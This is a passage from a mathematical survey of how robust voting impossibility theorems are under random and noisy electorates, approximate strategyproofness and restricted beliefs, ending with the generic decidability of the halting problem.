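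This rules out a perfect barrier to manipulation under impartial culture, but not a partial one. Friedgut and colleagues point out that only a small fraction of voters might be able to find a successful lie, either because the others have none or because they can't find it. Real votes are also far from uniformly random. Even a polynomial number of attempts can be enormous, since the general bound for this random search contains n⁶⁸.

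Walsh's experiments, and the fact that there are few possible ballots to check when there are few options, are stronger evidence that the computational barrier is weak in practice. They show directly that manipulation is usually easy for a voter with a computer and good information about the other votes. In large elections, though, a lone voter rarely has any lie that would succeed, and this protection does not depend on computational hardness.

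### Why the manipulation rate falls and the cycle rate does not

Mossel's lower bound on the cycle rate doesn't shrink as the electorate grows. With majority voting under impartial culture, a cycle depends on which candidate wins each pairwise vote, and adding voters doesn't make these results more likely to form a consistent ranking. A single voter, however, can manipulate the outcome only when there is a near-tie, and near-ties become rarer as typical margins grow.

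The Gibbard–Satterthwaite impossibility is therefore not robust if we measure violations by the share of manipulable profiles. As the electorate grows, that share falls to zero for plurality, even though plurality stays far from every strategyproof rule. At least under impartial culture, plurality in a large electorate avoids the impossibility for someone who worries only about manipulation by individual voters and accepts rare failures.

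The same impossibility is robust for three options when measured by total manipulation power, because the bound Cε⁶ does not depend on n. The two measures differ because one near-tie gives thousands of voters the opportunity to manipulate at once. The escape also fails if voters coordinate. In an electorate of a million, a coalition of √n = 1,000 voters, or 0.1% of the total, already has a substantial chance of changing the winner.

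## How the answer depends on the population of voters

Most of the bounds so far assume impartial culture, and no such bound can hold for every population. For example, if the options lie on a line and each voter's preference declines steadily on both sides of their favourite, majority voting with an odd number of voters never cycles.

A fair test therefore needs a population that nobody chose to suit the rule and from which we can learn something about real voters.

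### What impartial culture leaves out

Impartial culture makes every pairwise vote nearly a tie. With a million voters, the winning side gets less than 50.1% about 95% of the time. Real electorates often lean by several points, and their voters' rankings are not independent, because voters follow the same news and talk to each other. Xia (2020) notes in *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* that no alternative model has won wide acceptance.

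Some populations produce cycles more often than impartial culture does. If each voter picks one of the three rankings in Condorcet's example at random, about two thirds of the electorate supports each majority verdict in the cycle, so a large electorate almost always produces a cycle.

A small lean toward one ranking can have the opposite effect. Suppose each voter submits a b c with probability 25% and each of the other five rankings with probability 15%. On average, 55% of voters agree with a b c on each pair. With 1,001 voters, the majority disagrees with a b c on a given pair with a probability of only about 0.07%, so cycles are at least that rare.

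This is consistent with Mossel's theorem, which also covers independent voters who all draw from the same distribution, provided every ranking has positive probability. The theorem uses the same distribution to measure the distance between rules. In the leaning population, majority voting returns a b c at more than 99.7% of profiles, so it is very close to the degenerate rule that always returns a b c.

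Majority voting returns the ranking a b c here because this electorate prefers it, and it would return c b a in an electorate that leaned the other way. Its closeness to a fixed ranking is therefore not a fault. The theorem remains true for such populations but matters much less. A more informative test would drop independence without favouring any option in advance.

### Voters who influence one another

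Koehler and Mossel (2020), in *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem*, study such a population, using a model that the physicists Raffaelli and Marsili had introduced. Let d(x, y) be the number of pairs of options that the rankings x and y put in opposite orders. The probability of a profile (x₁, …, xₙ) is proportional to

exp(−(β/n) · Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ)),

where the sum runs over all i and j from 1 to n. The number β ≥ 0 sets the strength of the voters' influence on one another. At β = 0 the model is impartial culture, and a larger β favours profiles with less disagreement. Each voter's ranking, taken alone, is still uniformly random.

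The same distribution arises if voters keep revising their opinions. At each step, a random voter picks a new ranking, and each additional disagreement with the average ballot multiplies a ranking's probability by e^(−2β), or about 0.37 at β = 0.5.

For three options and a large electorate, Koehler and Mossel show that the probability of a Condorcet winner is

(3/2π) · arccos(3/(4β − 9)) for β < 3/4,

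and that it tends to 1 for β > 3/4.

| β | Correlation between the margins on two pairs | Condorcet winner | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.333 | 91.2% | 8.8% |
| 0.25 | −0.375 | 93.4% | 6.6% |
| 0.5 | −0.429 | 96.1% | 3.9% |
| 0.7 | −0.484 | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| 0.75 (limit) | −0.5 | 100% | 0% |

The first row is Guilbaud's figure. The expression 3/(4β − 9) is the correlation between the majority margins on any two of the pairs a against b, b against c, and c against a. Mutual influence enlarges the margins, but it enlarges their sum much less, because no single ranking contributes the same sign to all three. As β approaches 3/4, the sum becomes negligible compared with the margins. A cycle requires all three margins to have the same sign, so it can't occur when they sum to zero.

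Below the threshold, the influence on any one voter is very weak. At β = 0.5 with 10,000 voters, two given voters agree on a pair of alternatives about 50.009% of the time instead of 50%, but this is enough to make the typical majority margin about 1.7 times as large and cut the cycle rate by more than half.

The quantitative Arrow theorem also holds below the threshold, in the same form as under impartial culture, except that δ depends on β as well as ε. To prove this, Koehler and Mossel show that, as the number of voters grows, an event becomes vanishingly rare in their model exactly when it does under impartial culture. A family of rules that almost always avoided cycles in their model would therefore also do so under impartial culture, where Mossel's theorem applies.

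Above the threshold, a small lean in the electorate reinforces itself, and the probability of a majority cycle falls exponentially with the number of voters. The model is symmetric between the options, so each side of a comparison still wins half the time, and majority voting isn't close to any fixed ranking. If β is only slightly above 3/4, it isn't close to a dictatorship either, because each voter agrees with the majority only somewhat more than half the time. Majority voting therefore escapes Arrow's theorem in this population. If β is very large, the voters are nearly identical, so there is little disagreement to aggregate.

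Koehler and Mossel don't prove what happens at exactly β = 3/4, and their results for more options leave a gap. With q options, they prove the quantitative theorem for β < 1/(q − 1), while the electorate starts to settle into a lean once β exceeds 3/(q + 1), if not before. For four options, the gap runs from 1/3 to 3/5. They conjecture that the transition is at 3/(q + 1).

The escape also works only if influence spreads through the whole electorate. In a second model, each voter has one partner and influences nobody else. For three options, the chance of a Condorcet winner rises from 91.2% to a maximum of about 92.9% at β ≈ 0.503, then falls back toward 91.2% as β grows. In the limit of large β, partners always vote alike, so 10,000 voters behave like 5,000 independent ones. The quantitative Arrow theorem holds in this model for every β. Koehler and Mossel expect something similar in an electorate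 made up of a few close-knit communities with little contact between them, so more agreement within communities could make cycles more common.

### Letting an adversary choose the population

Smoothed analysis avoids the choice of a single population. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced it to explain why the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear optimisation, is fast in practice but extremely slow on some contrived inputs. The method takes the worst input an adversary can pick, adds a little random noise, and averages the running time over the noise. If this average is short for every starting input, the slow inputs must be isolated.

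Xia applied the idea to voting. The adversary assigns each voter a distribution over rankings from a permitted set, and each voter then independently draws a ranking from their distribution. The voters' underlying preferences can be correlated in any way, since only the noise has to be independent. Every permitted distribution must give each ranking at least some fixed positive probability.

Whether the probability of a majority cycle vanishes as the electorate grows depends on the mixtures of permitted distributions, which describe the average electorates that the adversary can create. A mixture has a cycle if its majority preferences form one, with a tie counting as a majority in either direction. If no mixture has a cycle, the probability of a majority cycle falls exponentially with the number of voters, whatever the adversary does. Otherwise, the adversary can keep that probability above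 a fixed positive level in arbitrarily large electorates.

Suppose the adversary can make each voter lean towards a b c or towards a c b, where a lean again means 25% for the favoured ranking and 15% for each of the others. Then a beats both b and c by 55% to 45% in every mixture, so cycles become exponentially rare as the number of voters grows. If the adversary can also make voters lean towards c b a, an equal mixture of this lean and the lean towards a b c is tied on every pair, and cycles no longer disappear.

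The same thing happens with any noise that treats all options alike, because the adversary can then spread the voters evenly over all the rankings, which makes the average electorate uniform. Cycles can therefore vanish only if the permitted set excludes some opinions or favours some options.

With three options, two near-ties would be enough to complete a cycle. So where cycles do vanish, at most one comparison is in real doubt for any particular choice by the adversary, and majority voting is close to a rule that fixes the other two. As in the leaning population above, this isn't a defect of majority voting, because it fixes the right comparisons without requiring advance knowledge of the population.

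### Equal treatment and a single winner

Xia obtained a more hopeful result for a different impossibility, the one Condorcet's profile showed earlier. No rule can always elect a single winner while treating all voters alike (anonymity) and all options alike (neutrality).

With three options, the conflict occurs only if renaming a as b, b as c and c as a leaves the number of ballots for each ranking unchanged. The rankings a b c, b c a and c a b must then have equal numbers of supporters, and so must the other three. These are four equations, each of which reduces the probability by a factor of about √n, so the conflict occurs at about 1/n² of profiles. Under impartial culture with 99 voters, this is about one profile in 11,000. For four options, the best possible rate is of order n^(−6).

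These rates hold for any noise that treats all options alike, but common ways of breaking ties don't achieve them. If a scoring rule such as plurality or Borda breaks ties alphabetically or by one fixed voter's ranking, it violates anonymity or neutrality with probability of order 1/√n in the worst case. Xia's alternative counts the voters who submitted each ranking, discards every ranking whose count equals another's, and breaks ties with the most common ranking left. This reduces the probability of a violation to at most order n^(−3/2) for three options and n^(−6) for four.

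### Thin boundaries and solid regions

*Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited* (Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas, 2022) explains why noise removes some violations and not others. It represents a profile as a point in space whose coordinates are the shares of voters who submit each ranking. With three options there are six rankings, and because their shares add up to 1, the space has five dimensions.

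In this version of the model, the adversary picks a profile, and the same kind of noise then perturbs every ballot independently. A parameter φ sets the amount of noise, from none at φ = 0 to impartial culture at φ = 1. In a large electorate of n voters, light noise shifts the profile only slightly. The random part of this shift is smaller still, of order 1/√n in each ballot's share, because individual changes mostly cancel.

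Their two main lemmas follow from this picture:

- If some violating profile lies inside a solid region where every profile violates the requirement, then under light enough noise the violation survives with probability approaching 1 exponentially fast.
- If all the violating profiles lie on a limited number of flat boundaries with no volume, then the probability of a violation after noise is at most of order 1/√n, whatever profile the adversary picks.

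Condorcet's cycle persists when a small share of ballots change. When a third of the voters hold each of the three rankings, two thirds support each pairwise majority verdict, so at least a sixth of the electorate must change their ballots to reverse one. If the noise changes each ballot with probability at most 1/12, the cycle survives among 999 voters more than 99.9999% of the time.

Violations of IIA and of Condorcet consistency also fill solid regions. Condorcet consistency requires a rule to elect the Condorcet winner if there is one. For a rule that picks a single winner, IIA means that b can't replace the winner a unless some voter changes their order of a and b. Suppose 40% of voters rank a first, b second and c third, 35% rank them b a c, and 25% rank them c b a. Plurality elects a, although b beats a by 60% to 40% and c by 75% to 25%. If the last group moved c to the bottom of their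 ballots, b would win without anybody having reordered a and b. The profile therefore violates both requirements, and changing 1% of the ballots can't prevent this, because a leads b by five points in first-place votes.

Under plurality, a tie between a and b requires their vote totals to be exactly equal, so tied profiles lie on a flat boundary. A small group can change the winner only when the profile is near such a boundary. If the group is much smaller than √n, where n is the number of voters, it can shift the vote shares by much less than random variation does. The probability that the profile is close enough to a boundary for the group to change the winner therefore tends to zero as n grows.

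Flanigan and colleagues apply the lemmas to several rules. Minimax elects the option whose worst pairwise result is least bad. Kemeny–Young finds the ranking with the fewest total disagreements with the voters' rankings and elects its top option. The majority criterion requires an option to win if more than half the voters put it first. Consistency requires that if separate parts of an electorate would all elect the same option, the whole electorate elects it too.

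| Rule | Condorcet consistency | Majority criterion | Consistency | IIA | No ties | No influence for small groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Violations survive | Always holds | Always holds | Violations survive | Violations fade | Violations fade |
| Other scoring rules | Violations survive | Violations survive | Always holds | Violations survive | Violations fade | Violations fade |
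| Minimax | Always holds | Always holds | Violations survive | Violations survive | Violations fade | Violations fade |
| Kemeny–Young | Always holds | Always holds | Violations survive | Violations survive | Violations fade | Violations fade |
| Copeland | Always holds | Always holds | Violations survive | Violations survive | Violations survive | Violations fade |

Copeland's rule is the exception for ties, because its ties can survive small changes to the profile. In Condorcet's cycle, each option has one win and one loss, so all three tie, both there and at every nearby profile. Flanigan and colleagues suggest that violations tend to fill solid regions because simple, understandable rules treat similar profiles similarly.

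The last column covers several kinds of influence. A group much smaller than √n can rarely gain by misreporting its preferences, staying at home, or moving an option down its ballots. In particular, plurality escapes the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, in the sense that a single voter can rarely manipulate it, for any electorate whose ballots contain some independent noise, not just under impartial culture.

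This escape from the impossibility fails if someone can tamper with the ballots after the noise is added. In the work on coalitions, Xia lets a second adversary change a fixed share of the votes after they are cast. For many common rules, the probability that a single voter can then manipulate the result stays above a positive constant as the number of voters grows. With a million voters and three options under impartial culture, the typical plurality gap between two options is about 800 votes. An adversary who controls 1% of the ballots can change 10,000 votes, which is enough to create a near-tie.

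The geometric test can give a very different result from impartial culture. Keller's quota rule with a 60% quota is an example. It always puts a over c, and it overturns its other defaults, a over b and b over c, only when at least 60% of voters oppose them. Among 1,000 voters drawn by impartial culture, a 60% majority against either default is so unlikely that cycles practically never occur. But if 70% of the electorate submits the ranking c b a, the rule overturns both defaults and puts b over a, c over b and a over c. Light noise almost never removes this cycle, because the profile is well inside a solid region. A low violation rate under impartial culture therefore does not show that violations will be rare in an electorate with a strong opinion.

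### How many voters realistic noise requires

The bound for thin boundaries is proportional to 1/(√n · p^(3/2)), where n is the number of voters and p is the smallest probability of any ranking under the noise. If p is ten times smaller, the same guarantee requires a thousand times as many voters.

Realistic noise makes p tiny, because a small shock seldom reverses a person's whole ranking. Flanigan and colleagues study the Mallows model, in which the probability of a ballot is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs it orders differently from the voter's original ranking. With φ = 0.1, two adjacent options swap about 9% of the time. But with six options, a complete reversal changes 15 pairs and has a probability of about 6 × 10^(−16). The general bound then gives no information below about 10^45 voters, even ignoring its other constants.

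For some rules the true requirement is far lower. The following table shows how the necessary number of voters grows with the number of options m and with 1/φ, leaving out constant factors:

| Rule | To make ties rare | To make manipulation by one voter rare |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | More than m⁵/φ is enough | More than m⁵/φ is enough |
| Borda | More than m⁶/φ is enough | More than m⁸/φ is enough |
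| Veto | At least 1/φ^(m−2) | At least 1/φ^(m−2) |
| Minimax | At least 1/(m·φ^⌊m/2⌋) | At least 1/(m·φ^⌊m/4⌋) |

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. Larger groups raise these requirements. For plurality, the sufficient number is squared when the group has n^(1/4) voters.

The veto rule shows where the exponential growth comes from. Suppose every voter ranks a and b in the top two places, in either order. Neither gets a veto, so they tie. The noise can break the tie only by moving one of them to the bottom of some voter's ballot, which happens with probability at most φ^(m−2) for each voter. With six options, φ = 0.1 and 1,000 voters, the tie remains at least 90% of the time. With ten options, it would take about 100 million voters to make one such ballot likely.

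The same electorate is easy to manipulate if every other option has at least one veto and some option has two or more. A voter who prefers a to b and has vetoed an option that others also vetoed can make a win outright by vetoing b instead.

If φ falls from 1/5 to 1/10 with six options, doubling the number of voters is enough to preserve the guarantee against ties for plurality and Borda. Veto needs 16 times as many voters and minimax 8 times as many, by the rates in the table. Plurality and Borda do better because small swaps can change their scores, while most swaps have no effect under veto.

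All these results assume that the noise affects each voter independently, which Flanigan and colleagues call a strong assumption. A scandal or economic news may shift many voters in the same direction. Such a shock could move an electorate into or out of a solid region of violations, which independent noise almost never does when there are many voters.

### Arrow's theorem under noise

Flanigan and colleagues show that Arrow's theorem, as usually stated, does not survive noise, even though violations of IIA do for all the rules in the first table. They use a version of the theorem for rules that elect one winner. In this version, unanimity requires an option to win if every voter puts it first, and a dictator is a voter whose first choice always wins.

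Their counterexample elects voter 1's favourite at every profile except one, so voter 1 is technically not a dictator. The rule violates IIA or unanimity only at profiles that resemble the exceptional one in very specific ways, and noise makes these exponentially rare. Flanigan and colleagues find this unsatisfying, since the rule avoids the impossibility only because non-dictatorship is so easy to satisfy.

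Flanigan and colleagues therefore propose a stronger condition, local non-dictatorship. A rule violates it at a profile if some voter can make any option win by ranking it first while everyone else's ballots stay fixed. The almost-dictatorial rule violates this condition at nearly every profile. They leave open whether any rule satisfies IIA, unanimity and local non-dictatorship with probability approaching 1 after noise. *Semi-Random Impossibilities of Condorcet Criterion* (2021), also by Xia, had left Arrow's theorem under this kind of noise to future work, and no later paper appears to have settled the question.

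Taken literally, though, the question has an easy answer, because exact unanimity is again too weak to exclude a rule that ignores the votes. A rule that always elects a never violates IIA. It also satisfies local non-dictatorship everywhere, because no voter can make b win by putting b first. It violates unanimity only when all the voters agree on a first choice other than a. If each of 100 voters keeps b in first place with probability at most 90% after the noise, they all put b first in fewer than one in 30,000 elections.

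For three options, the earlier proof by Friedgut and colleagues shows that every other answer is also degenerate under impartial culture, where the noise is at full strength. That proof uses the rarity of manipulation only to show that the choice between a and b hardly depends on where voters place c. A rule that rarely violates IIA has this property directly, so the rest of the argument applies.

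As the electorate grows, such a rule must therefore approach a dictatorship, approach a rule that elects one fixed voter's least favourite option, or give one of the three options almost no chance of winning. Local non-dictatorship excludes only the dictatorship, so a question worth settling must also require that every option has a real chance of winning and that the winner is not usually the last choice of one fixed voter. With those conditions, the answer for three options under impartial culture is no.

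## Allowing small violations instead of rare ones

The results on manipulation so far measure how often a voter can gain by lying, but not how much. Another relaxation allows voters to gain by lying, however often, as long as they never gain much.

### Limiting what a lie can gain

A rule is ε-strategyproof if submitting a false ranking never raises a voter's expected utility by more than ε, for any voter at any profile. A utility is a number for how much a voter values an option, and the expectation averages over any random choices the rule makes.

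The definition needs utilities on a fixed scale. Mennle and Seuken (2015) point out in *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* that multiplying all of a voter's utilities by 1,000 leaves their preferences unchanged but makes every gain 1,000 times as large. Without a fixed scale, only exactly strategyproof rules would satisfy the definition. The usual scale runs from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.01 means that a voter who lies gains at most 1% of the difference between getting their first choice and getting their last. The same ε may therefore be trivial to one voter but enough to motivate another, who has more at stake, to lie.

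The limit has to hold for every set of utilities that fits the voter's ranking. Mennle and Seuken show that this holds exactly when, for each number r, a lie raises the chance of electing one of the voter's r favourite options by at most ε.

This condition also shows why the relaxation usually needs a randomised rule. Without randomisation, a successful lie replaces the winner with an option y that the voter prefers. The chance of getting y or something better then rises from 0 to 1, so the rule fails for every ε below 1. A randomised rule can respond to one ballot by shifting the probabilities slightly.

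### Exactly strategyproof lotteries

Randomised rules can also be exactly strategyproof. The best-known example is the random dictatorship, which draws one voter at random and elects their favourite. A ballot matters only if its voter is drawn, and then honesty is best. In 1977 Gibbard found all such rules. Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2022), in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*, give the theorem in this form:

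A randomised rule is strategyproof if and only if it is a probability mixture of strategyproof rules, each of which either depends on only one voter's ballot or always elects one of two fixed options.

If the rule must also never elect a dominated option, meaning one that every voter ranks below the same alternative, only random dictatorships remain, though voters may have different chances of being drawn. Brandt and his co-authors prove that this result is robust. If there are m options and a dominated option never wins with probability above (1 − ε)/m, the rule is a mixture that uses a random dictatorship with probability at least ε. For example, if there are four options and a dominated one never wins more than 1% of the time, the rule is a random dictatorship at least 96% of the time. They also show that no strategyproof lottery can guarantee a Condorcet winner more than a 2/m chance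 of winning, which is 20% with ten options.

Procaccia (2010), in *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?*, asks how much of the highest score under a familiar rule a strategyproof lottery can secure on average. For plurality, the score is the number of first places. Suppose the leading option has a share s of them and the others split the rest equally, which is the worst case for a given s. A random dictatorship then elects an option whose expected share is s² + (1 − s)²/(m − 1). Dividing by s gives the fraction of the leader's score, and this fraction is lowest at s = 1/√m, where it equals

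2/(√m + 1).

The guarantee is 67% for four options and 18% for a hundred. Procaccia proves that no strategyproof lottery does better than order 1/√m.

The best guarantee for the Borda count and Copeland's rule is about one half. Although this sounds better, it is less meaningful because electing an option at random, without looking at the ballots, already achieves one half for both rules. For maximin (also called the minimax rule), Procaccia shows that no useful guarantee is possible.

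Range voting asks each voter to score every option from 0 to 1 and elects the option with the highest total. In *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2018) study what fraction of that highest total a strategyproof lottery can guarantee. With m options, their rule elects a random option with probability 3/4, and otherwise picks a random voter and elects one of that voter's √m favourites at random. It guarantees a fraction 0.37/m^(3/4), or about 1.2% with a hundred options, compared with 1% for always electing an option at random. No strategyproof rule that uses only rankings can do better than order m^(−2/3). With three options and many voters, the best guarantee for such a rule is somewhere between 61.6% and 64.1%. Strategyproof rules that also use the scores can guarantee more than 66%, but no strategyproof rule can guarantee 94%.

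### Adding noise to the count

Much better approximations become possible if voters may gain a little. Birrell and Pass (2011), in *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting*, show how to turn any deterministic rule into an ε-strategyproof lottery. For each option, let d be the smallest number of ballots that would have to change for the original rule to elect it. The original winner has d = 0. The lottery then elects each option with probability proportional to

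(1 + ε)^(−d/2).

One voter can change each d by at most 1, so a lie multiplies or divides each option's weight by at most √(1 + ε). The same limit applies to the sum of the weights. Each option's probability is its weight divided by that sum, so it grows by a factor of at most 1 + ε. The liar's expected utility therefore grows by at most the same factor. Since it was at most 1 before the lie, the gain is at most ε.

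The noise matters only in close elections. If at least d ballots must change to alter the winner, the lottery elects a different option with probability at most (m − 1)(1 + ε)^(−d/2). With three options and ε = 0.01, this bound falls below 1% when d is about 1,065. Moving one ballot from the leader to the runner-up cuts the lead by two, so under plurality a lead of about 2,130 votes is enough, which is a tiny margin among 100 million voters. But with 100 voters, the lottery elects even a unanimous favourite only 39% of the time, because no option is more than about 50 changed ballots away from winning. In general, ε must be well above 1/n for the noisy rule to resemble plurality.

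Birrell and Pass also give a version whose weights fall linearly to zero, so it never elects an option too far from winning. With 100 million voters, three options and ε = 0.001, the safe lead under plurality is about 24,000 votes. Birrell and Pass give the figure as 12,500 votes, but their measure counts changed ballots.

In a small group, mixing two rules works better than adding noise. One such mixture uses plurality with probability ε and a random dictatorship otherwise. It is ε-strategyproof, since a lie can help only when plurality decides, and it always elects a unanimous favourite. Mennle and Seuken prove that, among the best possible rules for each ε, the first small increase in ε brings the greatest improvement per unit of ε. The improvement from the plurality mixture is still modest, because at ε = 0.01 it uses a random dictatorship 99% of the time.

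The mixture is also a counterexample to a theorem of Birrell and Pass, which states that for ε below 1/(nm³) only Gibbard's exactly strategyproof mixtures are ε-strategyproof. This mixture is ε-strategyproof, but it is not exactly strategyproof however small ε is, because a voter who is almost indifferent between a hopeless favourite and the runner-up can gain by ranking the runner-up first. The paper's proof considers only voters with evenly spaced utilities, who would lose more than they gain from this lie.

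### What the noise costs

If a deterministic rule can elect at least three options and isn't a dictatorship, no ε-strategyproof lottery can match it with high probability at every profile. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, there is a profile where some voter can lie to replace the winner x with an option y they prefer. Suppose a lottery matches the rule with probability at least p both before and after the lie. The lie then raises the chance of y or something better from at most 1 − p to at least p. An ε-strategyproof lottery allows a rise of at most ε, so p can't exceed (1 + ε)/2. For ε = 0.05 the limit is 52.5%, which is stricter than the 70% that Birrell and Pass derive for three options.

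Resisting coalitions requires a smaller ε, because a group of t voters can multiply each probability by up to (1 + ε)^t. In an electorate of 100 million, limiting each member of a coalition of 10,000 to a gain of about 1% requires ε = 10^(−6) by this calculation. The leader then needs a margin of about 21 million votes to win with 99% probability.

Noisy plurality gets around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem when the electorate is large and voters act alone. It nearly always elects the plurality winner unless the result is close. Its guarantee requires no assumption about the population, unlike the claim that plurality is rarely manipulable, and it holds even for a voter who has seen every other ballot. But voters must be willing to forgo gains below ε, which Birrell and Pass think is plausible because lying may be unpleasant and finding a successful lie takes effort. The losing side in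 a close election must also accept that a random draw decided it.

### Restricting voters' utilities or beliefs

Another approach rules out every gain, but only for some voters. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (Lederer, 2025) requires strategyproofness only for voters whose utilities belong to a chosen set. One rule in the paper elects any option that a majority puts first, and otherwise draws at random from the options that somebody puts first. With three options, this rule is strategyproof for voters who value their second choice no more than halfway between their last and first.

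Suppose a voter's utilities for three options are 1, u and 0, no option has a majority, and each is somebody's favourite. Voting honestly gives the voter an average utility of (1 + u)/3. If the voter can give their second choice a majority by ranking it first, lying gives them u, which is larger only when u is above 1/2.

Lederer also proves that the impossibility returns when voters are nearly indifferent between their top two options. A rule that is strategyproof for such voters and never elects a dominated option can't guarantee an option ranked first by ℓ of the n voters much more than the ℓ/n chance of winning that the option has under a random dictatorship.

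One can also restrict what voters believe. In a large election nobody knows all the other ballots, so a voter might lie only if lying helps on average, given their beliefs. A natural assumption is that each voter regards the others' rankings as independent draws from one distribution. Andrew McLennan showed in 2011 that this restriction still leaves only random dictatorships if a rule must treat all voters alike, never elect a dominated option and be strategyproof for every such belief.

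Leung, Lui and Pass (2018), in *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs*, prove a robust version of this result. They replace the condition on dominated options with a very weak one, requiring only that each option win with probability at least 1 − ε at some profile where every voter ranks it first. The rule's probabilities at every profile are then within a constant times ε of a random dictatorship's, and the constant doesn't depend on the number of voters.

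The same three researchers propose a way out in *Voting with Coarse Beliefs*, which assumes that the probabilities in a voter's belief are multiples of some minimum step, such as 5%. Their main example is a modified plurality rule that repeatedly eliminates every option whose first-place count is too far behind the leader's and recounts the ballots among the remaining options. When no more options drop out, ordinary plurality picks the winner.

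Suppose there are 100 million voters and the permitted gap is n^(3/4), or one million votes. A voter who thinks in steps of 5% expects any two options either to have equal support or to differ by at least five million votes. Random variation is only on the order of 10,000 votes, so this voter is almost certain which options will survive and sees almost no chance of changing this. The survivors all have equal expected support, so the voter does best to vote for their favourite among them.

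The expected gain from lying is thus exponentially small. To remove it, Leung and colleagues use, with exponentially small probability, a rule under which every lie leaves the voter worse off. This step requires a minimum gap between a voter's utilities for any two options they don't value equally.

Under this rule, the winner can have up to a million fewer first-place votes than the leader. The assumption about beliefs also excludes the voters with the most reason to lie. Someone who follows the polls closely may expect an option to trail by almost exactly one million votes, and can then hope that their own vote will decide whether it survives.

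### Scores for Arrow's conditions

To measure small violations of Arrow's conditions, Sana and colleagues applied their scores for IIA and unanimity to 1,070 Scottish local elections, most of which had six to nine candidates. They compared plurality, the Borda count, the single transferable vote, and two rules that give one point to each of a voter's top two or top three candidates. These are the scores for the Renfrewshire election mentioned earlier:

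| Rule | IIA score | Unanimity score |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Top two | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Top three | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Plurality | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Single transferable vote | 0.73 | 0.44 |

A unanimity score of 0.44 means that, for some pair of candidates, only about 31% of voters agree with the collective ranking. Across the Scottish elections, the Borda count most often scored highest on both measures. It also did best in simulated elections with 1,000 ballots each, where the candidates' strengths ranged from nearly equal to very unequal.

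This comparison doesn't show that the Borda count is the best available rule, because it omits another rule that Sana and colleagues describe. That rule follows the pairwise majorities, discarding the narrowest ones until no cycle remains. They prove that no other rule has a higher unanimity score at any profile. When the majorities contain no cycle or tie, removing a candidate doesn't change how the rule orders the others, so it also has a perfect IIA score.

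Their "Quantitative Arrow's Theorem" restates the exact theorem, so it gives no lower bound on violations. A partial bound is easy to derive for three options. Suppose a rule decides by majority when only two options remain, as the Borda count, plurality and the single transferable vote all do. If the majorities form a cycle, any collective ranking contradicts at least one of them. Removing the third option then reverses the order of that pair, so the IIA score is at most 2/3.

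Under impartial culture, about 8.8% of profiles in a large electorate have such a cycle, so the average score of any such rule is at most about 0.97. The rule that follows the majorities reaches this value by violating IIA substantially at profiles with a cycle and not at all elsewhere.

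## When rare failures are searched for, repeated or unusually important

A low violation rate limits how often a method fails on inputs drawn from one distribution. It offers less protection if people care mostly about unusual inputs, if someone searches for failures, or if the method runs so often that at least one failure becomes likely.

If a method fails on a share δ of all inputs and the important inputs make up a share s, it may fail on as much as δ/s of the important ones. A method with a 0.1% failure rate could therefore fail on a tenth of the important inputs if they are 1% of the total, and on all of them if they are 0.1%.

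### Deciding whether almost every program halts

The halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program eventually stops, is an extreme example. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm gives the right answer for every program. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov 2013, first published in 2006) shows that an algorithm can do so for almost every program in one standard model of computation.

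The model is a Turing machine whose head moves along a tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At each step, the machine's internal state and the symbol under the head determine what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. The tape has a left end, and if the head moves left from the first cell, it falls off and the computation ends, but this does not count as halting.

A program with n states is a table of 2n such instructions, and we draw each one at random. As long as the machine keeps entering new states, it keeps using new instructions, so the head is equally likely to move left or right. A head that moves at random from the first cell falls off at the first step half the time, within 100 steps 92% of the time, and eventually with probability 1. A program with a million states has only about a 0.5% chance of reusing a state in its first 100 steps, so the 92% figure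 is approximately right for it. As n grows, the share of programs that fall off before reusing a state approaches 100%.

The algorithm runs the program for at most n steps. If the program halts or falls off before reusing a state, the algorithm reports which happened. Otherwise it gives no answer.

The algorithm never answers for a program that executes a loop, because such a program has to reuse a state. But nearly every program people want to know about has loops. For example, a program could go through the even numbers above 2 and halt at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and the algorithm gives no answer for it.

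The result also depends on the tape having an end. For a tape infinite in both directions, Hamkins and Miasnikov could guarantee an answer only for the roughly 13.5% of programs with no instruction to halt. Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, calls effects like the falling head "an anomaly stealing the result". He illustrates them with an artificial version of C++ in which a program halts at once unless the first half of its text consists of spaces. Almost every program then halts for a trivial reason, although the language can still express everything C++ can. The fixed-order voting rule had a similar flaw, since it rarely produced cycles only because it hardly ever used the votes.

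### Results that limit such algorithms

An algorithm for the halting problem is generic if it never gives a wrong answer and the share of programs it leaves unanswered tends to zero. Myasnikov and Rybalov (2008) proved in *Generic complexity of undecidable problems* that this share can't shrink exponentially fast. Valmari explains that this is because every program has many copies with extra states that the machine never enters.

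If the original has m states, its copies make up at least (4(n+1))^(−2m) of all n-state programs, because each of the original's 2m instructions is one of 4(n+1) possibilities. This share shrinks only polynomially as n grows. If the share of programs the algorithm leaves unanswered shrank exponentially, the algorithm would have to answer for at least one copy once n was large enough. Running the algorithm on all the copies in parallel would then settle whether the original halts, which Turing proved impossible in general.

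For other ways of writing programs, no generic algorithm exists. *On the Generic Undecidability of the Halting Problem for Normalized Turing Machines* (Rybalov, 2017) proves this for programs whose first instructions may not refer to states with large numbers, on tapes with or without an end. Every Turing machine has an equivalent program of this kind. The restriction makes early repeats more likely, which undermines the random-walk argument.

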